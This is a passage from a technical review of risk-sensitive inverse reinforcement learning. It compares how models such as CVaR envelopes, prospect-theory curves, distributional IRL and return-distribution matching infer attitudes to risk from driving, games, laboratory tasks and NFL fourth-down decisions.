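RS-IRL contains RN-IRL as a special case, so statisticians call the two models nested. This is a different sense of the word from the one in "nested risk measures". A fair comparison on the training data has to penalise the larger model for its extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) amounts to subtracting 1 from the log-likelihood for each estimated parameter. For each parameter, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, or 1.15 for ten choices.

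| Model of the ten choices | Estimated parameters | Log-likelihood | After AIC penalty | After BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, true costs, $\beta = 1$ | 0 | −11.13 | −11.13 | −11.13 |
| Risk-neutral, fitted $\beta \ge 0$ | 1 | −6.93 | −7.93 | −8.08 |
| CVaR, fitted $\alpha$ | 1 | −5.00 | −6.00 | −6.15 |
| Risk-neutral, fitted crash cost | 1 | −5.00 | −6.00 | −6.15 |
| Risk-neutral, fitted belief | 1 | −5.00 | −6.00 | −6.15 |

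Both criteria reject the risk-neutral model with the true costs, but neither can distinguish between the models in the last three rows, which make the same predictions with the same number of parameters. Comparing only the first and third rows would seem to give strong evidence of risk aversion, although a hatred of crashes or a mistaken belief would fit the data just as well.

In the driving simulator, RS-IRL had eight more parameters than RN-IRL and was trained on about 40 choices. To score better than RN-IRL, it would need to raise the log-likelihood by more than 8 under AIC and by more than 14.8 under BIC. These thresholds are probably too strict, because some limits on the envelope don't affect the predictions and so can't cause overfitting. The usual theory behind both criteria also assumes a smooth likelihood that peaks away from the edge of the permitted range, but the RS-IRL likelihood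 has kinks, and a risk-neutral driver lies at the edge, where $\alpha = 1$.

Testing on new data removes the need to count parameters, but the choice of score still matters. The error score in the simulator study favours confident predictions, even overconfident ones. Suppose a model's preferred trajectory is the right one 80 percent of the time, and the only alternative is 2 metres away. Raising the probability of the preferred trajectory from 0.8 to 0.99 cuts the average error from 0.64 to 0.41 metres, but lowers the average log-likelihood of the new choices from −0.50 to −0.93. Held-out log-likelihood would therefore be a fairer test of RS-IRL's advantage in the simulator.

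No score can separate models that make the same predictions in every test situation. If the test drives resemble the training drives, the models of the risk-averse, crash-hating and mistaken drivers will tie again. The analyst has to hold out a whole type of situation, for instance by fitting the models to drives behind an unpredictable car and testing them on drives where an impact is certain.

### Few disasters to learn from

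The situations that would distinguish the models are rare in ordinary recordings and have little influence on a maximum likelihood fit. Suppose a recording contains 999 routine choices and one emergency, the only situation where a wrong prediction could kill someone. A model that gives the driver's emergency braking a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.9 loses 2.9 in log-likelihood, but it gains 3.0 if it makes each routine choice 0.3 percent more probable. Maximum likelihood therefore selects this model even though it predicts the emergency badly.

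On real roads, the observer also has to estimate the probabilities. If the car ahead braked in 4 of 40 recorded situations, the best estimate is 0.1, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.24. That includes 0.219, so the observer can't rule out that the "mistaken" driver is right about how often the car brakes. With 40 brakings in 400 situations, the interval narrows to between 0.07 and 0.13. For events that happen once in thousands of hours, few data sets are large enough. The driving experiments avoided this problem because the researchers set the probabilities themselves.

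The scarcity also makes costs hard to estimate. Drivers almost never face a certain crash, so natural driving reveals only the product of a crash's cost and some weight. A weight of 0.1 and a cost of 43.9 give nearly the same product as a weight of 0.219 and a cost of 20. Researchers can create the missing situations in a simulator, but a driver who crashes there only loses points or is briefly embarrassed, so the cost of a real crash has to be estimated from another source.

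### Carrying the wrong cost into a new situation

Suppose a manufacturer fits a risk-neutral model to the cautious driver and programs an automated car with the resulting crash cost of 43.9. The car behaves as the driver would want as long as crashes remain unlikely. But when a collision is otherwise inevitable, the car accepts any swerve with a cost below 43.9 to avoid it, even though the driver would put the cost of the collision at 20. The swerve could do more than twice the damage it prevents, in an emergency when nobody has time to correct the car.

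The engineers can make a second error by adding their own safety margin. If they don't know that the crash cost already includes the driver's caution, they might have the car plan with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.456$. The car's planner then values the risk of staying close at $0.219 \times 43.9 = 9.6$, compared with the driver's value of 4.4 and the average cost of 2. The car will accept long delays that neither the driver nor the engineers would have chosen.

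If the driver hung back only because they mistakenly believed that cars brake more often than they do, a car with accurate statistics could follow more closely, and an informed driver would agree. But if the driver hung back out of risk aversion, following more closely would override what the driver wants. The manufacturer can't decide how closely the car should follow from recordings in which the two drivers behave alike, and using a single shaped cost hides the need to decide.

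## Other statistical models of risk-sensitive behaviour

Several other methods estimate an attitude to risk from behaviour by fitting a curve that weighs good and bad surprises, a utility function, or distorted probabilities, rather than a risk envelope. They differ from the method of Singh and colleagues mainly in what the analyst must fix in advance. Researchers have tested most of them on simulated demonstrators, so there is much less evidence about how well they predict people's behaviour.

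### Weighing good and bad surprises

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built their model on prospect theory. The reference point that separates gains from losses is the person's own assessment of an action, so an outcome is a gain if it turns out better than assessed and a loss if it turns out worse. In terms of costs, a person assesses an uncertain cost $Z$ at the number $m$ that solves

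$$\mathbb{E}[v(m - Z)] = 0, \qquad v(y) = \begin{cases} k_+\, y^{\zeta_+} & \text{if } y > 0 \\ -k_-\, (-y)^{\zeta_-} & \text{if } y \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The ratio of $k_-$ to $k_+$ sets how much more losses count than gains, and the exponents set how the curve bends on each side. If all four numbers are 1, $m$ is the expected cost.

If losses count 2.53 times as much as gains and both exponents are 1, the driver choosing between staying close and hanging back assesses the cost of staying close at 4.39. The outcome is better than that by 4.39 nine times in ten and worse by 15.61 one time in ten. At this assessment, the expected gain, $0.9 \times 4.39$, and the weighted expected loss, $0.1 \times 2.53 \times 15.61$, both equal about 3.95. With $\beta = 1$, the driver hangs back 80 percent of the time, as observed.

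This version of the model is a coherent risk measure, and its envelope allows weights on braking from 0.042 to 0.219. Other exponents produce attitudes that no coherent risk measure allows. If losses and gains count equally but the exponent for losses is 1.5, the driver assesses the cost of staying close as 5.9 and hangs back. If all the costs are divided by ten, the driver assesses it as 0.26, less than the 0.3 for hanging back, and stays close. The model can therefore describe someone who avoids a risk when the possible losses are large but accepts it when they are all scaled down.

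It can also describe people who take risks. With both exponents at 0.5 and equal weights, the driver values staying close at 0.24, far below that option's average of 2. Ratliff and Mazumdar note that in experiments with one-off choices, the exponents are typically below 1 and losses have a heavier weight.

Like Singh and colleagues' drivers, the people in this model assess risk stage by stage, but they look ahead indefinitely and discount later outcomes. Ratliff and Mazumdar compute the assessments with a form of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running assessment of each action and corrects it after every experience. Ordinary Q-learning changes the assessment by a fraction of the surprise, whereas their version first applies the curve $v$ to the surprise. When the fraction is 0.01, each quiet drive lowers the loss-averse driver's assessment of staying close by 0.044, and each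 sudden braking raises it by 0.395. One braking cancels nine quiet drives, so on average the assessment does not change.

Ratliff and Mazumdar treat the rewards as known and estimate the parameters of the curve by minimising a loss on the observed actions, usually the negative log-likelihood under the Boltzmann model. The gradient depends on the derivative of each assessment with respect to each parameter, and they prove that these derivatives solve an equation much like the Bellman equation. For the loss-averse driver, raising the weight on losses by 0.1 lowers the assessed value of staying close by about 0.135.

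The usual prospect-theory curve is infinitely steep at the reference point if an exponent is below 1, so even a very small surprise can produce a disproportionate correction, and the algorithm has to take tiny steps. Ratliff and Mazumdar shift the two halves of the curve slightly to make the slope finite, and prove that Q-learning with the shifted curve converges when the rewards are bounded.

### Tests in a grid and with taxi prices

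The first test used a small grid world, where an agent earned 1 at one final square, lost 1 at others, and gained or lost 0.1 elsewhere. It moved in its intended direction 93 percent of the time and otherwise slipped in one of the other seven. Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated agents with five styles of behaviour, from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse, and fitted curves to 1,000 runs from each. In a harder test, they fitted three kinds of curve to 10,000 runs from an agent with a prospect-theory curve. The table gives the average total-variation distance between the agent's action probabilities and the fitted ones.

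| Fitted curve | Agent had the same kind of curve | Agent had a prospect-theory curve |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.015 to 0.047 | 0.015 |
| Smoothed prospect theory | 0.010 to 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Exponential | 0.0003 to 0.002 | 0.054 |

The exponential curve has only one parameter and was the easiest to recover when it was correct. When it was wrong, its error was more than three times that of the other curves, because it can't bend one way for gains and the other way for losses. All three curves still predicted the agent's most likely path, so an observer who checked only the path would not have noticed the mistake.

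The second test concerned passengers who see a surge price and decide whether to ride now or wait. Ratliff and Mazumdar used Uber's prices and travel times in Washington, D.C., and estimated how the surge multiplier changes every three minutes. When the multiplier is at its highest value, 2.2, it stays there with probability 0.55 and returns to the normal price with probability 0.09. Waiting is therefore risky, and it also makes the passenger less satisfied with the eventual ride. The fitted model closely reproduced each passenger's probability of riding, and more loss-averse passengers took the ride sooner.

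Although the prices and travel times came from real data, the passengers' decisions to ride or wait were simulated, so this test doesn't show that the model describes Uber's customers. In the journal version of *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019) kept only the grid world and listed estimating the reference point as an open question.

### Fixing the form of the risk measure

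Singh and colleagues have two objections to this approach. The first is that the analyst must know the risk measure and the utility function in advance, which is difficult in most applications. The analyst does need to know the form of the curve, but the method estimates its parameters. In the harder grid test, using the wrong form raised the error from 0.015 to 0.054, although the simulated agent otherwise matched the model's assumptions exactly.

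An envelope can represent a driver who overweights braking but is relaxed about lane changes. Ratliff and Mazumdar's curves can't, because they respond only to the size and probability of each outcome, but they can represent a driver who fears crashes but not scratches, which an envelope can't. Ratliff and Mazumdar also argue that their parameters are easier to interpret, since each describes sensitivity to risk or loss. An envelope with eight limits is harder to summarise, as the attempt to explain participant 6's early braking showed.

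The second objection is that every gradient step requires solving the person's whole planning problem, which can take a lot of computation. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Ratliff and Mazumdar used, even ordinary risk-neutral planning can need about 90 sweeps through all the states to reduce an initial error a hundredfold. A grid has few states, but the positions and speeds of two cars vary continuously. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on maximum entropy IRL generally have this problem. They avoid it by assuming that drivers look only a few disturbances ahead, so the saving depends on people actually planning that way.

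### Fitting a utility to whole histories

Lazzati and Metelli object that the demonstrators in Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, like those in Singh and colleagues' model, ignore what they have already earned or lost. Lazzati and Metelli's own model uses expected utility, and their two algorithms, CATY-UL and TRACTOR-UL, estimate the utility when the reward is known.

Both algorithms find the best plan for a candidate utility function by including the total reward so far, rounded, in the state. The person receives the utility of the final total at the last step and nothing before then.

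Both also use a compatibility score, which measures how far the demonstrator's behaviour would fall short if the candidate utility were correct. In terms of a disutility $D$ of the total cost $Z$, the score is

$$\mathcal{C}(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{observed}}[D(Z)] - \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[D(Z)].$$

A score of zero means that the behaviour is optimal under $D$. With several environments, the scores are added together.

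For the driver who hangs back eight times in ten, let costs of 0 and 20 have disutilities of 0 and 20, and let $d$ be the unknown disutility of a cost of 3. Staying close has an average disutility of 2.

| $d$ | Average under observed behaviour | Best possible average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2.25 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 (risk-neutral) | 2.8 | 2 | 0.8 |

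CATY-UL checks whether a candidate utility's score is within a tolerance that the analyst has chosen. With a tolerance of 0.2, it accepts every $d$ from 1 to 2.25 and rejects risk neutrality.

TRACTOR-UL searches for a single utility with a score near zero. At each step it finds the best plan for the current candidate and simulates the totals that this plan produces. The gradient is how often each total occurs in the observed behaviour minus how often it occurs under the plan. At $d = 1$, the best plan always incurs a cost of 3, but the driver does so only 80 percent of the time, so the slope of the score is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ and the algorithm raises $d$. When $d$ is above 2, the best plan never incurs a cost of 3, so the slope is 0.8 and the algorithm lowers $d$.

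After each step, the algorithm moves to the nearest utility function that increases with the reward and whose slope stays within a limit. It returns the average of all the utility functions it has visited. Because the score is convex, the search can't get stuck at a poor local optimum, unlike the search for an envelope and cost weights.

TRACTOR-UL's assumption that the demonstrator is optimal is a weakness in this example. An optimal person mixes two options only if they are equally good, so only $d = 2$, at which the driver is indifferent between the options, has a score of zero. The Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ instead attributes the two exceptions to noise and estimates $d$ at 0.61, which is much more risk-averse. TRACTOR-UL is therefore better suited to people who state a considered plan than to recordings of people who sometimes make mistakes.

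Lazzati and Metelli also prove how much data the algorithms need. To judge one utility, the number of demonstrations grows with the square of both the number of steps and the required precision, so doubling the steps or halving the permitted error takes about four times as many. To judge many utilities at once, or to find one with TRACTOR-UL, the bound grows with the fourth power of both, so either change takes about sixteen times as many. The number of demonstrations does not depend on the number of states in the environment, but learning the transition probabilities takes more samples when there are more states.

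### What fifteen people planned to do

Lazzati and Metelli tested TRACTOR-UL on the plans of 15 members of their laboratory, 10 of whom had taken past earnings into account. The participants knew all the rewards and probabilities. Whatever utility the algorithm started from, it converged fastest with very large steps, and the best step size for one participant was 100. They attribute this to the large number of utilities that fit a participant's plan in a single environment. In simulations with several environments, fewer utilities fitted and the best steps could be much smaller. Fast convergence on one participant's plan therefore doesn't show that the algorithm has found that person's actual utility.

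The participants also didn't have to carry out the plans they described. Someone who says they would gamble once they have earned enough may act differently in practice. Counting history-dependent answers also doesn't measure how well a fitted utility predicts new choices. Singh and colleagues tested such predictions in driving experiments, but their model omits the memory that most of these 15 people used. Neither study shows whether adding memory would improve predictions of driving, where the relevant total might be the number of recent near misses.

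### Players who reason about each other

In the driving experiments, the leader's manoeuvres were random and did not respond to the follower. On a real road, the other driver is also trying to predict what you will do. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, model this with two players who can each be mistaken about how the other thinks. (A Markov game is a sequential decision problem with more than one decision-maker.)

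A level-1 player assumes the other player will accommodate whatever they do. A level-2 player assumes the other is a level-1 player, and so expects them to push ahead. Tian and colleagues stop at level 2, citing studies in which most people reason no further. Each player chooses actions according to the Boltzmann model.

The players also distort probabilities according to cumulative prospect theory, the theory behind Kwon and colleagues' model. With the setting that Tian and colleagues used, a player weights a 90 percent chance of a good outcome at only 0.59 and a 10 percent chance at 0.20. This distortion can therefore make a player more or less cautious. A level-1 player, who expects the other to give way, becomes less sure that the other will and holds back, while a level-2 player, who expects the other to push ahead, becomes more hopeful and takes chances.

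Tian and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation of two people leaving a room through different doors. Distorted probabilities helped two level-1 players leave without colliding or blocking each other, but made success less likely when at least one player was at level 2.

The inverse problem is to recover each player's rewards, distortion of probabilities and level of reasoning from their movements. Tian and colleagues estimate the rewards and the distortion by gradient ascent on the likelihood. They treat the levels as hidden and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one after every move. If a level-2 player would wait 80 percent of the time in some situation and a level-1 player would wait 20 percent of the time, seeing a player wait raises the probability of level 2 from 0.5 to 0.8.

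In a test on 100 simulated pairs of paths, the method correctly identified the two players' levels in 86 and 92 percent of cases. The correlation between estimated and true rewards averaged 0.88, compared with 0.54 for a risk-neutral maximum entropy method.

This comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from modelling risk, because the risk-neutral method also had no levels of reasoning and treated the other player's path as known in advance. A version with levels but undistorted probabilities would have separated the two effects. This matters because a player who waits might be a level-2 player with accurate probabilities or a level-1 player who distorts them. The simulated players followed the fitted model exactly, which makes such cases easier to tell apart than they would be with people.

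The model is also poorly suited to catastrophes. The convergence proofs require every reward to be at least 1 and cap the largest reward. In the experiment, a collision earned 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, every other reward would have to be below about 1.6. Since all outcomes count as gains, the model leaves out the special weight that people give to losses. The costs in Singh and colleagues' model have no such limits.

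### When the costs themselves are random

A person may avoid an option because its reward is unpredictable, even if they can foresee everything else. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate a distribution of rewards for each action. A neural network outputs the mean, spread and sometimes skew of each distribution. They assume that the observer has only recordings of behaviour and can't experiment in the environment.

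Most IRL methods look for rewards under which the demonstrator's average total is at least as good as that of the learned policy. Wu and colleagues compare the full distributions, using first-order stochastic dominance. In terms of costs, the demonstrator dominates the learner if, for every threshold, the demonstrator's total cost is at least as likely to stay below it. Suppose the demonstrator's total cost is always 5, while the learner's is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The averages are the same, so matching averages leaves nothing to correct. But in the better half of cases the learner's cost is lower by 5, which Wu and colleagues count as a violation of dominance of size $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$.

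The algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward distributions to reduce these violations and improving the policy under a risk measure that the analyst chooses. Most of the experiments used CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$. Wu and colleagues leave learning the risk measure from the demonstrations to future work.

Fixing $\alpha$ affects what the method can infer about the rewards. For a normally distributed cost, CVaR is the average plus 2.06 standard deviations at $\alpha = 0.05$, but only 0.80 standard deviations at $\alpha = 0.5$. If a person treats an option as 2.06 worse than its average, the cost may have a standard deviation of 1 and the person may be very cautious ($\alpha = 0.05$), or the standard deviation may be 2.6 and the person only moderately cautious ($\alpha = 0.5$). A researcher who fixes $\alpha$ chooses between these explanations before seeing the data. Singh and colleagues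 instead fix the cost of each outcome given the weights, and estimate how cautious the person is.

In a five-by-five grid, one goal gave a reliable reward and the other gave a variable reward averaging 1. A risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten runs. From these runs, the method recovered both the high average and the variability of the other goal's reward. A Bayesian method that matched only averages missed the variability.

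Wu and colleagues also used 159 sequences of mice moving freely, divided into ten kinds of movement such as grooming and sniffing. They compared the inferred rewards with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. The average inferred reward for each movement correlated at about 0.3 with the average dopamine level, and a skewed distribution fitted better than a symmetric one. This is evidence that behaviour carries some information about how much an animal's internal rewards vary, but not about how averse the animal is to that variation.

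The largest tests used simulated running robots that received a large penalty 10 percent of the time when they ran too fast or leaned too far. Each method learned from ten runs by expert agents that had learned to avoid the penalties. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |
| Distributional IRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
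| Copying actions directly | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE (risk-neutral) | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL (risk-neutral) | 826 | 192 | 240 |

The two risk-neutral methods did worse than copying the expert's actions. Offline ML-IRL was also at a disadvantage because its model of the robots' movements came from data on risk-neutral behaviour. The comparison between variants of the new method is more informative. On HalfCheetah, with scores rescaled so that the best variant had 1 and the worst 0, matching averages instead of distributions reduced the score from 1 to 0.22, with everything else unchanged. But the experts were also trained with CVaR, so the method already assumed the right kind of attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues found that other risk measures also worked if they weren't too far from the expert's.

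Engineers who train a language model on human feedback with a CVaR objective make a similar choice. They estimate a reward from people's ratings, then train the model to maximise the CVaR of that reward instead of its mean. They set $\alpha$ according to how cautious they want the model to be and don't infer it from the raters, who may be more or less cautious. A good result with such an objective is therefore no evidence about people's attitudes to risk.

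### Copying the distribution of outcomes

Imitation learning trains an agent to act as the demonstrator does, which may not require inferring costs or attitudes to risk. Standard methods match the demonstrator's average performance. Santara and colleagues (2017) and Lacotte and colleagues (2018) extended imitation learning to risk. Santara's method matches the demonstrator's average while optimising CVaR, and Lacotte's aims to match both the average and the CVaR at a level the analyst chooses.

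Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, argue that this captures too little of the demonstrator's attitude to risk. For example, suppose two drivers each have an accident in 10 percent of cases. The first driver's accidents always cost 20, while the second's cost 10 or 30 with equal probability. The drivers have the same average cost and the same CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, but only the second ever has an accident that costs 30. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that both earlier methods produce memoryless policies, although matching CVaR can require memory.

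They instead match the whole distribution of totals, again assuming that the reward is known. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which for totals is the average gap between the two distributions after sorting the outcomes of each from lowest to highest. They prove that an agent can match any demonstrator exactly by choosing its actions based only on the state, the time step and the total so far. Rounding the rewards to a grid adds an error of at most the number of steps times the width of the grid, so five steps on a grid of 0.01 add at most 0.05.

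The simplest algorithm, RS-BC, counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each combination of state, time step and rounded total, then chooses actions in the same proportions. A second algorithm, RS-KT, also uses the environment's transition probabilities and needs considerably fewer demonstrations.

The guarantee is weakest for rare disasters. If the Wasserstein distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the averages differ by at most $\varepsilon$, but the CVaRs can differ by as much as $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With a distance of 0.1, the largest possible error in CVaR rises from 0.2 at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 10 at $\alpha = 0.01$. A stricter measure of distance would not be practical. Lazzati and Metelli show that matching the distributions in total variation may require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

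Copying the demonstrator's actions avoids the need to distinguish risk aversion from a high cost placed on crashes, but it gives the agent no basis for acting in new situations. RS-BC picks an action at random for any combination of state, time and total that the demonstrator never reached. Recordings of careful driving contain few near-collisions, so in an emergency the agent might be as likely to accelerate as to brake. An agent with a fitted envelope and cost function would rank those actions by their consequences, though it may rank them wrongly.

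## Comparisons of fit in other human tasks

Researchers in neuroscience, robotics and sports statistics have also compared risk-sensitive and risk-neutral accounts of human decisions. Most of their tasks are simpler than driving. In the laboratory studies, the researchers set the costs themselves, so they could estimate participants' attitude to risk without also inferring the costs.

### Steering a ball through noise

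In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010) asked six people to steer a virtual ball to the centre of a target line. The ball took one second to reach the line while random forces drove it sideways, and participants moved a handle to push it back. They received penalty points for pushing, in proportion to the square of the force, and for missing the centre, in proportion to the square of the distance. Their task was to keep their average total as low as possible.

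With these costs, the amount of noise makes no difference to what a risk-neutral person should do. In a one-step version, the ball is a distance $x$ from the centre, a push of $u$ brings it closer, and then normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ moves it again. The expected cost is

$$u^2 + (x-u)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The noise only adds a constant, so the best push is always $x/2$. Under the entropic risk measure, the assessed cost is instead

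$$u^2 + \frac{(x-u)^2}{1 - 2\gamma\sigma^2}$$

plus a constant, as long as $2\gamma\sigma^2$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the best push is $0.56x$ when the variance is 1 and $0.83x$ when it is 4. A risk-averse person pushes harder when there is more noise, accepting a larger certain cost to reduce an uncertain one.

Each participant completed 1,400 trials, with two levels of noise and two levels of penalty for pushing. Nagengast and colleagues used regression to measure how strongly participants reacted to the ball's position. Five of the six reacted significantly more strongly under high noise when the penalty was low, and four did when it was high. None was significantly risk-seeking. They also tested and rejected three other explanations: incomplete adjustment to the handle's sensitivity, a preference for hitting the line at a right angle, and imperfect vision combined with delayed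 reactions.

Changing the relative weights of pushing and missing can't reproduce this result. Different weights would change how strongly a risk-neutral person reacts, but equally at both noise levels. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of cost shaping than the cost weights in the driving simulator are. This reading still depends on the assumption that participants adopted the squared costs as their own. A risk-neutral person who privately cared about the fourth power of the miss would also push harder under more noise. A private cost that levelled off for large misses, as some research on pointing suggests, would make them push less hard as noise increased.

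Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*, found another departure from risk neutrality in a task where people inferred a target's position from noisy feedback. When responses had a cost, people shifted towards lower-cost ones if they were very uncertain about the target.

### Learning from good and bad surprises

Ratliff and Mazumdar tested their model, which applies a nonlinear function to each prediction error, on simulated agents. Shen and colleagues had already fitted a model of this kind to people in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Thirty young adults played 80 rounds of an investment game. In each round, they decided three times how much to invest, from 0 to 3 euros, in a fictitious stock. The amount they invested determined which stock they saw next, so to plan well they had to consider more than the immediate return.

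Seventeen participants mostly followed the path with the highest average return, 90 per round. Six mostly followed a path that lost 9.75 on average, and seven had no clear preference. Shen and colleagues fitted three models to each person's choices by maximum likelihood: standard Q-learning, a version that applies a curve to surprises, and a version that applies the same kind of curve to rewards, as in expected utility theory. They compared the models by BIC, which penalises extra parameters. On the log-likelihood scale, after this penalty, the surprise model was 250 points better than standard Q-learning, and the expected utility model was only 12 points better. Each model has a single figure for all participants, so a few people could account for most of the gain.

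The 17 people on the most profitable path looked close to risk-neutral, but a risk-seeking person would choose the same path, so the task is weak evidence of their attitude to risk. The six on the losing path are harder to interpret. Its returns had a standard deviation of 6.9, compared with 14.9 for the best path, but its average was about 100 lower. On these figures, hardly any degree of caution about the total return would justify choosing it. These participants may have been cautious about each decision separately, or they may have invested so little at first that they never learned where larger investments led.

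The comparison also used brain scans taken during the game. The assessments from the fitted surprise model correlated with activity in several regions, including one associated with reward, but those from standard Q-learning did not, even at a lenient statistical threshold.

*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes a similar result by Niv and colleagues, whose participants learned about options with the same average reward but different variability. A model that learned at different rates from good and bad surprises fit better than a standard learning model or one with a curved utility function. People who learned faster from bad surprises were more risk-averse.

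A model of this type can also fit better in a task where attitudes to risk don't matter. In *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk*, Shahdoust, Cowan and colleagues (2026) had 47 people bet on whether a card was higher or lower than an opponent's hidden card, winning 50 cents if they were right and losing 50 cents if they were wrong. Of five models, the one with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises did best on both AIC and BIC, and it most closely matched 31 participants' winnings over time.

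Although Shahdoust and colleagues call this model risk-sensitive, each bet could only win or lose 50 cents, so the better bet was the one more likely to win, as with Ellsberg's urns. The better fit is therefore evidence about how people learn from wins and losses rather than about whether they avoid risk.

### Risk-averse and risk-seeking choices in a maze

Kwon and colleagues studied single decisions in their yellow-light and cup-stacking experiments. They also ran a smaller study in which 17 people planned routes through mazes. Each game had two versions of a maze, with the same walls but different rewards. Players could see the rewards in both versions but didn't know which one they were in. One version had a 95 percent probability and the other had 5 percent. Players had two minutes to finish, which was too little time for most of them to calculate the best route.

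Kwon and colleagues fitted a noisily rational model and one based on cumulative prospect theory to each person's route in one game, then tested both models on the person's route in the other game. The prospect-theory model predicted the new routes significantly better overall. This test is more informative than their online cup-stacking study, where they scored the models on the choice frequencies they had used to fit them.

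The players made both risk-seeking and risk-averse choices:

| Option most players chose | Average | Option most players rejected | Average | Players choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of 25 | 1.25 | A certain 2 | 2 | 12 of 17 |
| 0.9, plus a 5% chance of 0.1 more | 0.905 | 1.6, with a 5% chance of losing 10 | 1.1 | 15 of 17 |

A person who treats the 5 percent chance as slightly more than 8 percent would make both choices. The gamble for 25 is then worth more than 2, and the possible loss of 10 outweighs the higher certain reward. CVaR with the stated probabilities can't explain the first choice at any $\alpha$, because it never values a gamble above its average. Singh and colleagues' envelopes can explain both choices if every distribution in the envelope gives the unlikely maze a probability above 8 percent. A risk-neutral model with a mistaken belief about that probability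 can also explain both.

Risk-seeking can also depend on what people are used to. In the card task of *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits*, people leaned more towards the more variable option when both options were better than expected than when both were worse. A Bayesian model with a CVaR parameter fitted best in the original study and in a replication. A coherent risk measure applied only to the outcomes on offer can't produce this change, because it is translation invariant.

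### Fourth downs in American football

In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance 10 yards. On the fourth, the coach can try to gain the remaining distance ("go for it"), attempt a 3-point field goal, or punt, which gives the opponent the ball farther from scoring. If going for it fails, the opponent usually gets the ball in a better position than after a punt.

Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, estimated coaches' attitudes to risk from the 2014 to 2022 National Football League seasons. They valued each possible next situation by the points scored on the play plus the average points advantage afterwards. They assumed that a coach chooses the action with the highest $\tau$-quantile of this value, so a low $\tau$ describes a cautious coach. At $\tau = 0.3$, the coach compares the values that each action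 reaches or exceeds about 70 percent of the time. In one situation, with 38 yards to the end zone and 4 yards needed, the best action changes from punting to kicking a field goal to going for it as $\tau$ rises.

The quantile is a form of value-at-risk, so it doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes below it are. Sandholtz and colleagues choose the $\tau$ that leaves the smallest share of decisions unexplained, rather than estimating it by maximum likelihood. Their method counts all unexplained decisions equally, however far they are from the model's optimal choice.

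They also found the $\tau$ that best describes a risk-neutral policy and compared the coaches' estimates with it. In their own half of the field, no coach had a median estimate above the risk-neutral one. In the opponent's half, about half the coaches were risk-seeking when their chance of winning was 20 percent or less. The coaches' tolerance for risk rose over the nine seasons, especially in the opponent's half.

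Some of this risk-seeking probably comes from measuring value in points when coaches want to win. Suppose a team is 4 points behind with time for one play. A field goal that succeeds 95 percent of the time is worth 2.85 points on average but can't win the game. A touchdown attempt that succeeds 30 percent of the time is worth only 1.8 points on average, but wins the game if it succeeds. A coach who cares only about winning attempts the touchdown, which looks risk-seeking when value is measured in points.

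Sandholtz and colleagues checked this by applying their method to the recommendations of a program that maximises the estimated chance of winning. When a team was likely to lose, the program's recommendations in the opponent's half appeared more risk-tolerant than the decisions of all but four coaches, even with the fourth quarter excluded. By the program's estimates, most of the coaches who appeared risk-seeking were therefore still too cautious to maximise their chance of winning.

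The program's estimates may favour going for it too strongly. Teams that are good at short advances go for it more often, so the recorded success rates may overstate an average team's chances. Coaches also usually have only two realistic options, which limits how precisely the method can estimate $\tau$. Below about 0.2 or above about 0.8, changing $\tau$ hardly changes the best policy, so a coach who always punts could have any of the lowest values.

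### Where risk-sensitive models fit better

The studies differ in what the researchers and participants knew, and in what the participants could lose.

| Task | Participants | Costs known to the researchers? | Probabilities known to the participants? | Worst outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball | 6 | Yes | Learned by practice | Points penalty | Risk-neutral model fails for most |
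| Investment game | 30 | Yes | Learned by playing | Losing round | Surprise model fits better |
| Card bets | 47 | Yes | Learned by playing | Loss of 50 cents | Better fit, but no evidence of risk aversion |
| Yellow light | 30 | Yes | Depended on the condition | Imagined 500-dollar ticket | Better fit only when stopping was worse on average |
| Mazes | 17 | Yes | Yes | Loss of 10 points | Better prediction of new routes |
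| Fourth downs | Professional coaches | Assumed | Judged from experience | Lost match | Mostly cautious, but no direct comparison of predictions |

The clearest pattern is that risk-sensitive models fit better when people prefer the option that is worse on average. In the yellow-light study, the prospect-theory model fitted far better when most people stopped even though accelerating was better on average. When stopping was better on average, the models' fits did not differ significantly.

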